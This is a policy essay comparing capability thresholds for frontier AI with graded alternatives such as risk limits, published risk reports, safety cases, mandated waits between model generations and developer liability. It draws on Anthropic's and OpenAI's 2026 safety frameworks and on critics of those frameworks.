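The 2 °C target was less stable than a good focal point should be. Governments were discussing 1.5 °C within a year, and in the Paris Agreement they aimed to keep warming well below 2 °C while trying to limit it to 1.5 °C. A larger problem is that a temperature target does not specify how much each country should cut its emissions. Barrett and Dannenberg wrote in 2012 that the pledges made under the Copenhagen Accord virtually guaranteed that the world would miss 2 °C. Victor and Kennel (2014), in *Ditch the 2 °C warming goal*, complained that the target let politicians appear to be acting while doing little,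 and proposed tracking a wider set of the planet's vital signs.

A target that countries miss may still lead them to do more than they would have without one, as the experiment comparing an uncertain threshold with no threshold suggests. But the climate record also suggests that governments can agree on a number long before they agree on who will bear the cost of meeting it. An AI capability threshold is better designed in this respect, since it is attached to safeguards that each developer is supposed to adopt for its own models.

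### What spread between AI companies

In its February 2026 review of its policy, Anthropic said it had hoped the policy would encourage a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards and their voluntary standards later shape the law. It had also viewed capability thresholds as good points at which to move from acting alone to acting with others. On reaching one, it would adopt the safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. For the highest thresholds, it expected to need governments' help and hoped that the world would clearly see the dangers by then.

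The race to the top partly happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and GovAI counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic by early 2026. Some companies also built classifiers to block help with biological weapons. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice incorporated the idea that developers of the most advanced models should write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

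The thresholds did less to create agreement about danger. Anthropic concluded that its hope for such agreement "did not play out in practice", although it saw some effect. It blamed the ambiguity of its tests and a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over safety. It wrote that government action was not "happening organically as AI becomes more capable or crosses certain thresholds".

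The practice of having a framework spread most easily. Publishing one takes fairly little effort, and anyone can see whether a company has done it, so it makes a good focal point. The more demanding part, stopping or slowing down when safeguards are not ready, did not become law in the same way. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that regulation had not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause in certain circumstances. In his experience, policymakers were much more willing to require what companies already did. He also changed his mind about how the race to the top works, and now expects companies to copy the visible good practices of a rival whose staff believe in them. He puts less weight on competition over the wording of policies.

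One commenter on Karnofsky's post declared that "if-then commitments are dead". The commenter had wanted AI safety advocates to ask for immediate limits on how much computation companies could use. Many advocates had worked on conditional promises instead, because people who doubted the danger could accept them. The commenter thought this failed because nobody developed clear tests for the "if" and the companies that promised a "then" regretted it.

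That claim overstates what happened, since Anthropic's commitment did produce safeguards and a dozen companies still have frameworks. It is more persuasive as a criticism of using thresholds to coordinate rivals. People who disagree about AI can sign the same conditional promise because each expects something different to follow from it. When the condition seems to be coming true, they disagree again, and an unclear test lets everyone keep their original opinion.

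Under METR's original proposal, which Karnofsky quotes, a company could continue its work if it thought its competitors were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them. It would have to tell its employees, board and government that this work was no longer safe. Some people imagined that the disclosure would cause productive public alarm. Karnofsky now expects that, in a climate like that of early 2026, hardly anyone would react, and other developers would learn that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

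### Anthropic's promises about its competitors

Anthropic's current policy includes promises that depend on what other companies do. The main ones concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research. Anthropic sets out these promises in an appendix, which leaves one important case open.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
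| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
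| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic also makes a broader promise. If it has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, and it could adopt that safeguard at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match that standard. It won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime. GovAI considers this promise valuable and wants other companies to copy it.

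The second row resembles the all-five agreement in the game, because Anthropic commits to wait if all the relevant competitors have done their part. But it lacks two features that made the agreement work. The other developers have not signed it, so a competitor that improves its safeguards can't be sure that anyone except Anthropic will respond. A single careless competitor also releases Anthropic from the promise. In the game, a rule that needs every player is easy to defeat and gives the willing players a reason to go ahead without the last one.

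Limited information is another difficulty. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. Companies test their strongest models in private, sometimes months before release. A competitor could have excellent safeguards that Anthropic cannot verify, or a dangerous model that Anthropic has not heard of.

The default therefore matters a lot. GovAI explains that the old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to weaken them if competitors did not have similar ones. The new policy starts from a lower level, and Anthropic will add the stronger safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two policies might lead to similar behaviour. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, the stronger safeguards stay in place only under the old policy. A developer faces the same choice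 about the burden of proof when it tests its own model, but there the uncertainty is about the model rather than other companies.

The old default had already weakened. According to GovAI, in 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer had passed a threshold, or would imminently pass it, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have tried to persuade the US government to act.

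OpenAI's 2025 framework had a similar clause. If two companies reserve the right to fall to each other's level, one lapse can spread. Improvements can also spread if both promise to rise to each other's level, but one company has to improve first. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in situations its promises do not cover, and it has since delayed training, so it might go first even without a promise to do so.

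These promises may already matter. The first applies when Anthropic has a highly capable model or "will imminently develop" one, and the company declared its automated-research threshold met in November 2026. But competitors can respond to a threshold only if they can see that someone has crossed it, and Anthropic's unpublished forecasts gave them little evidence of this.

In his February post, Karnofsky described the promises in this part of the policy as an attempt to signal intentions, and thought that solving a coordination problem would require a different sort of mechanism. He feared that a firmer promise to pause whenever competitors' safeguards were unproven could commit Anthropic to something very costly that nobody thought was a good idea.

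### Whether the AI race is a coordination problem

Karnofsky has a more basic objection to using thresholds to coordinate rivals, because he does not think most of them want to coordinate. He made this argument in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2025, when he worked at Anthropic and his wife, a co-founder, was its president.

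Karnofsky doesn't think AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would rather slow down together than race. He believes too many people in AI would rather race. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may accept them for a chance at an enormously successful business. He expects that if Anthropic withdrew, its competitors would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. He thinks progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his concerns left the industry.

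Karnofsky denies that AI companies would all prefer a world in which everyone slowed down. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's official explanation that its 2026 policy was "driven by a collective action problem". GovAI also thinks the collective action problem is real. The two views are easier to reconcile if "collective action problem" means only that the total risk depends on what all the companies do, which Karnofsky can accept.

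In the five-developer game, if one company sees no value in the safeguards, it will never sign, so an all-five agreement will never take effect. The other four can still cooperate and gain 0.5 each. If two companies see no value in the safeguards, the other three would lose by going ahead, so they won't cooperate either. No choice of threshold will persuade the unwilling companies. Somebody would have to impose a penalty of more than 3.5 units on them, compared with 2.5 for a company that values the safeguards but hopes to free ride. Karnofsky similarly thinks that really low risk would require rules that everyone has to follow.

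Competitors that welcome Anthropic's withdrawal may still support a mutual slowdown, which weakens one part of his argument. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, every player is glad when a rival gives up an advantage, even players who would eagerly sign a deal that bound everyone. Whether the AI race is a coordination problem depends on whether the companies would accept a deal to slow down together and let each other check compliance. His claim that many of them don't believe in the risks is better evidence, because it concerns what they want.

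The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether other companies might slow down at least a little if they had one fewer serious competitor. Karnofsky agreed that progress would slow, but thought this would be mostly because fewer people would be working on AI. He would welcome a slower pace, other things being equal, but thought Anthropic's departure would do harm on balance.

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questions the common assumption that companies cannot coordinate to limit the danger. Grace points out that four of the people supposedly trapped in the arms race say AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. If a few such people control much of the frontier, there could be fewer unwilling companies than Karnofsky thinks. However, people who say AI is dangerous may still be unwilling to stop, and the leaders of four companies could not bind a fifth.

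Karnofsky also suggests in his February post that a company that paused alone and fell behind might have less influence over any later agreement, because the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw. A fixed threshold in one company's policy could force such a pause when its rivals saw no reason to join. He allows that the situation could change, and the proposals to pace AI development that company leaders made or supported later in 2026 are some evidence that it has.

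## Graded alternatives to capability tiers

A policy for a risk that rises smoothly can act before a model reaches a named capability level. It could limit the risk directly, require the developer to argue at each stage that the risk is acceptable, slow development, or charge the developer for the danger it creates. All of these ideas have supporters, and Anthropic and OpenAI tried some of them in 2026. Each still requires a yes-or-no decision, though often about something other than what a model can do.

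### Limits on the risk itself

Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. This is a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed similar limits for AI.

A capability threshold doesn't specify how much risk its writers were willing to accept. A company that has to set a limit on risk in advance will find it harder to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it poses is fine. The company can also compare different dangers and spend money where it prevents the most harm. And it can replace safeguards that work badly, because only the limit is fixed.

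Koessler and colleagues nevertheless want companies to keep basing decisions mainly on capability, because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable and a company that must stay under a risk limit has a reason to produce low ones. They would instead use the limit indirectly, to help set capability thresholds. Someone first chooses an acceptable level of risk, then traces the steps that lead from a model's abilities to harm. This shows the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, which becomes the capability threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

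For an invented example, suppose a regulator decides that a model may add no more than 0.01 percent a year to the probability of a catastrophic biological attack. A simple estimate of the added risk is

added risk = n × u × (1 − e)

Here n is the number of serious attempts by novices each year, u is how much the model raises an attempt's chance of success, and e is the fraction of this added risk that safeguards remove. Suppose experts expect one attempt every two years, so n is 0.5. Without safeguards, the added risk reaches the limit when u is 0.01 percent divided by 0.5, or 0.02 percentage points, and the developer first needs safeguards at that point.

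| Rise in a novice's chance of success | Added yearly risk without safeguards | Fraction of it that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 percentage points | 0.01% | None |
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.05% | 80% |
| 1 percentage point | 0.5% | 98% |
| 10 percentage points | 5% | 99.8% |

The risk and the protection it requires both rise smoothly, so the limit itself doesn't require tiers. But the policy would still be tiered if the developer could build only three packages of safeguards, which remove 80, 98 and 99.8 percent of the risk. It would need the first package when the risk before safeguards reached 0.02 points, the second at 0.1 and the third at 1, and it would have to stop at 10.

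The last row is close to Karnofsky's example, in which the threshold is a 10 percent chance of success. With these numbers, a company that added no safeguards before that threshold would let the yearly risk rise to 500 times the limit.

The numbers are the weak part, because every threshold in the table would be ten times lower if attempts were ten times as common. Nobody could measure the first threshold directly, either. If novices could never succeed alone and had a 0.02 percent chance with the model, researchers would need about 15,000 novices for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. The trial described earlier had 153 participants. A company would instead have to test a related ability, such as whether the model can spot the mistake that defeats most beginners, and guess how that ability relates to success.

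Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose the limit, because the choice involves weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a later paper, also starts from expected harm, but that doesn't settle how much harm is acceptable. Even once a limit is chosen, Koessler and colleagues would use it to inform decisions about training and release, not to settle them automatically. That seems right while the estimates are so poor, but it gives companies back some of the discretion the limit was supposed to remove.

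### Reports on overall risk

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its fixed lists of controls for future levels with regular published arguments about its overall risk. Its risk reports cover all its public models and internal models that could pose significant extra risk. According to GovAI, the company uses the reports to assess overall and marginal risk and to explain why it decided to go ahead. A change in risk can appear in the next report even if no model has crossed a threshold.

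Marginal risk, the danger a company adds to what others already create, can be misleading. Suppose five companies offer similar models, any one of which would give a terrorist enough help to carry out an attack. Withdrawing one model would change almost nothing, so each company could honestly report a marginal risk near zero, however large the danger from all five. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic requires both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, to approve the report if the company's decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk.

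The February policy promised external review of a report only if the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted the report. The reviewer would then consider whether the redactions materially changed the conclusions. The policy therefore still used a capability threshold to help determine when an outsider would review a report. Another outside reviewer would check every year whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures, but a company can follow its procedures and still be wrong about the risk. GovAI wrote in March that Anthropic would effectively be "grading its own homework".

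Review soon went further in practice. By May, METR had challenged part of the February report. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Banking has a precedent for this, as supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. By November, Anthropic had agreed to an assessment by METR and begun working with such evaluators.

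METR's criticism shows one advantage of reports over levels. Anthropic had published a rating with its reasons, so METR could accept that the risk was low and still argue that the reasons were inadequate. If a company announces only that a model is below a threshold, outsiders have much less to dispute.

Reports are less effective at stopping a risky release. GovAI points out that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release would not cause the same reaction as a broken promise to pause. GovAI's researchers disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to see it more positively, partly because no other company explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. They still wanted firmer promises, such as minimum staffing for safety goals, or board approval before Anthropic releases any model above a certain capability. Requiring board approval would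 add another capability threshold, but crossing it would trigger a decision by the board instead of a package of safeguards.

### Safety cases

A safety case has to convince someone before work goes ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes one as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to release in a particular setting. The setting matters because the same model may be safe for a hundred vetted researchers but unsafe for the public.

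Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that strong controls would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted despite its abilities. For much more powerful systems, it might rely on the advice of other AI systems that have proved credible. Developers make the first argument when they report that a model is below a capability threshold. As models improve, that argument weakens and developers have to lean more on the others. This shift can be gradual, so safety cases are well suited to risk that rises smoothly.

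*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies share their safety cases and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules. In September 2026, OpenAI applied the idea to training, writing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

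*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes how OpenAI's safety process for training runs should work. A team documents how OpenAI trains the model to behave well, confines it and monitors it. Someone outside that team then looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem undermines the safety case.

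The vetoes are yes-or-no decisions, and they are less reliable than they may look. Suppose each of three executives with a veto would miss a fatal flaw 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. But the executives work for the same company, read the same documents and worry about the same competitors, so they will often make the same mistake. Giving a veto to an outsider would probably add more protection than giving one to a fourth executive.

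In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards that change as a model moves from research to public release. During research, OpenAI confines the model. The company tests the model's alignment before staff use it, then monitors it closely. For public release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse. Training takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Researchers can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These stages are easier to apply than capability levels because moving between them is a discrete event that everyone in the company can recognize, but a weak model and a very strong one can be at the same stage.

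Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases would stop a dangerous release. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under great pressure to let development continue, and companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". An industry standard for such complicated arguments would also be hard to write, and regulators might favour some companies over others.

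Westover also objects that a company that stops only when it can't defend a release is assuming it will be able to stop at the last moment. Thieves could also steal its methods before it released anything. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this objection, because they apply during training and require the company to secure its systems. They don't address the worry about pressure, since the people with vetoes are OpenAI's own executives.

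Westover also warns that safety cases could hold AI back for too long. If no compelling case is possible, a strict auditor would refuse every powerful model and a lenient one might approve them all. The strictness of a flexible standard may therefore depend on who applies it, while a fixed threshold leaves more of the decision to whoever wrote it.

### Limits on speed

A rule about pace doesn't need anyone to estimate how dangerous a model is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a law that stops AI from improving itself too fast, but rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. The law would make developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) linked the shorter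 wait to pressure from investors to keep up with competitors. Safety and security staff can use the new model during the wait, which Anthropic may lengthen later.

The length of the wait is fixed, but its effect grows with the danger it is meant to limit. Suppose a new model lets researchers work s times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of d days, they continue with the old model and finish work that would have taken d/s days with the new one, so the wait delays them by d × (1 − 1/s) days.

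| How much the new model speeds up research | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 8 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 81 days |

The rule slows research only a little if AI contributes little to it, and more as AI takes over the work, without anyone having to decide when a model has crossed a line. It also limits how often a cycle of self-improvement, in which each model helps build the next, can repeat. A 14-day wait allows at most about 26 cycles a year, and a 90-day wait allows about four.

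A 14-day wait between generations still allows twenty-six generations a year, which is a very loose limit. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and considers a case in which AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by at most 84 days, and six waits of 90 days by at most 540. Häggström would rather stop altogether, and compares Amodei's plan to driving a little more slowly through fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei answers that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor at once. That is true, but the value of the delay depends on the safety work done in the meantime.

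Graded alternatives still need yes-or-no decisions in their definitions. Anthropic's wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by training a series of slightly better models. Someone also has to decide which research counts as safety research, and many improvements in reliability would make a model both safer and more capable. Evaluators inside a company could check this much better than outsiders.

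Westover prefers cruder rules as a stopgap. Developers might not be allowed to use any model less than six months old for AI research, or the government might cap the computation they use for it. Westover thinks that, ideally, a competent organisation would continually decide how much and what kind of research was worth doing. But people could not agree on such a system or write it into law. So even someone who wants the pace of research to follow the risk closely may choose a crude limit because it is easier to enforce.

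Amodei's proposed law would also include capability thresholds. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, explains that they would block training or deployment if a model's safety and security had not improved along with its abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a similar suggestion from OpenAI, under which companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of shared thresholds. One way to judge when a model reaches a threshold would be perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, but OpenAI left the exact thresholds open. Both companies returned to thresholds when they proposed rules for the whole industry. A company can use a long argument about risk to make its own decisions, but rivals need something they can check about each other.

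Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it down. A leading company could gain from a rule that kept every company in its current position. Amodei's November proposal partly addresses this concern, because government testers or licensed third parties could block both training and release, but it doesn't settle who would decide how long the wait lasts.

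### Making developers pay for the risk

In principle, a charge could track a smoothly rising risk more closely than any of these rules. If developers had to pay for all the harm their models caused, their expected bill would rise with every small increase in danger. The earlier invented example, in which a developer could build a model at c = 3, shows how this would change the developer's choices.

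| Choice | Developer keeps without liability | Developer keeps if liable for all harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release at c = 3 with the safeguards | $200 million | $40 million |
| Hold the model just below the cut-off | $464 million | −$36 million |
| Release at c = 3 without the safeguards | $600 million | −$200 million |

Full liability makes the safest of the three choices the most profitable. The developer no longer gains by staying just under a threshold, and nobody has to set one.

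However, no company could pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe. Suppose this developer could pay at most $50 billion. At c = 3, the safeguards would reduce its expected liability from $40 million to $8 million a year. Because they cost $400 million and would save it only $32 million, the developer would do better to take the risk. Liability therefore works better for moderate harms than for the disasters that capability thresholds are meant to prevent.

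The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. A developer would then pay for the risk it had taken while it could still afford to. This would help only if a smaller accident came before a catastrophe. Compulsory insurance would make developers pay sooner, and an insurer could raise the premium a little with each more dangerous model. But the insurer would need the same risk estimates that Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable, and it too could pay only a limited amount. Whether to cover a model at all would also still be a yes-or-no decision.

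Courts might need thresholds as well. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, argues that without common standards, courts are less certain about who is liable. It calls on federal agencies to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. A developer's legal responsibility would then depend partly on tiers set by the government.

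### How the alternatives compare with tiers

| Approach | Fit to a smooth risk | Ease of checking | Resistance to pressure | Usefulness to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tiers | Poor within a tier | Good in cybersecurity, where direct tests exist; poor in biology | Weak when crossing a threshold is very costly | Some warning of what a model can do |
| Risk thresholds | Good | Poor, because estimates may be far off | The limit is firm, but the estimate can bend | They reveal how much risk someone has accepted |
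| Risk reports | Good | Poor without access to the company | Weak unless a bad report has consequences | High, because they give reasons |
| Safety cases | Good | Needs experts with inside access | Depends on who can refuse | High if the company publishes them |
| Waiting periods | Fairly good for self-improvement; poor for misuse | Good with inside access | Strong if set by law | Predictable, but uninformative about danger |
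| Liability | Good for harms the developer can afford | Left to the courts | Fairly strong, since the developer can't waive it | Compensation, though only after harm |

The approaches that track risk most closely generally need the most judgement, which makes them harder to check. Tiers also take judgement, but they give staff a target to build towards. Anthropic presumably added its roadmap because a risk report provides no such target.

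How easily a company can weaken a rule under pressure depends less on whether the rule is graded than on who applies it. Anthropic could change its 14-day wait as easily as it could rewrite its tiers. A safety case that an outside auditor can reject may bind a company more tightly than a capability threshold the company can reword.

### Graded duties with a few hard limits

Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. As with radiation doses, a hard limit rules out the worst cases and a graded duty applies below it.

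A similar combination for AI would shrink the step at each threshold. In the earlier example of gradual spending, a developer at c = 3 would already be spending about $291 million a year on safeguards. If a hard limit at that point required the $400 million package, crossing it would add $109 million in spending instead of $400 million. The developer would have much less reason to hold its model back or argue about test results, and people would have some protection even below the limit.

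Some hard limits could depend on events that nobody has to interpret. Staff may disagree for months about whether a model could help a novice build a weapon, but they can easily establish whether someone answered an alert in time, whether a model reached the internet or whether 14 days have passed. OpenAI's automatic pauses already work like this. But such rules barely measure how dangerous a model is, and a company could obey all of them while training something catastrophic. At least one limit therefore has to concern the danger itself. That limit could be a capability threshold in cybersecurity, where direct tests exist, but in biology a developer would probably still have to act on suspicion.

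The graded duty is the part most likely to fail. If a company decides for itself how much risk reduction is reasonable, it may do very little until it reaches the limit, where it would face nearly the whole $400 million step. An agreed price for each unit of risk would help, as in the NRC's guidance on radiation, but nobody can yet measure AI risk well enough to apply one with confidence. Until someone can, the duty needs outside evaluators with access to the company's work and the power to block a model. Anthropic has given evaluators the access, but only a law like the one Amodei proposes would give outsiders that power.
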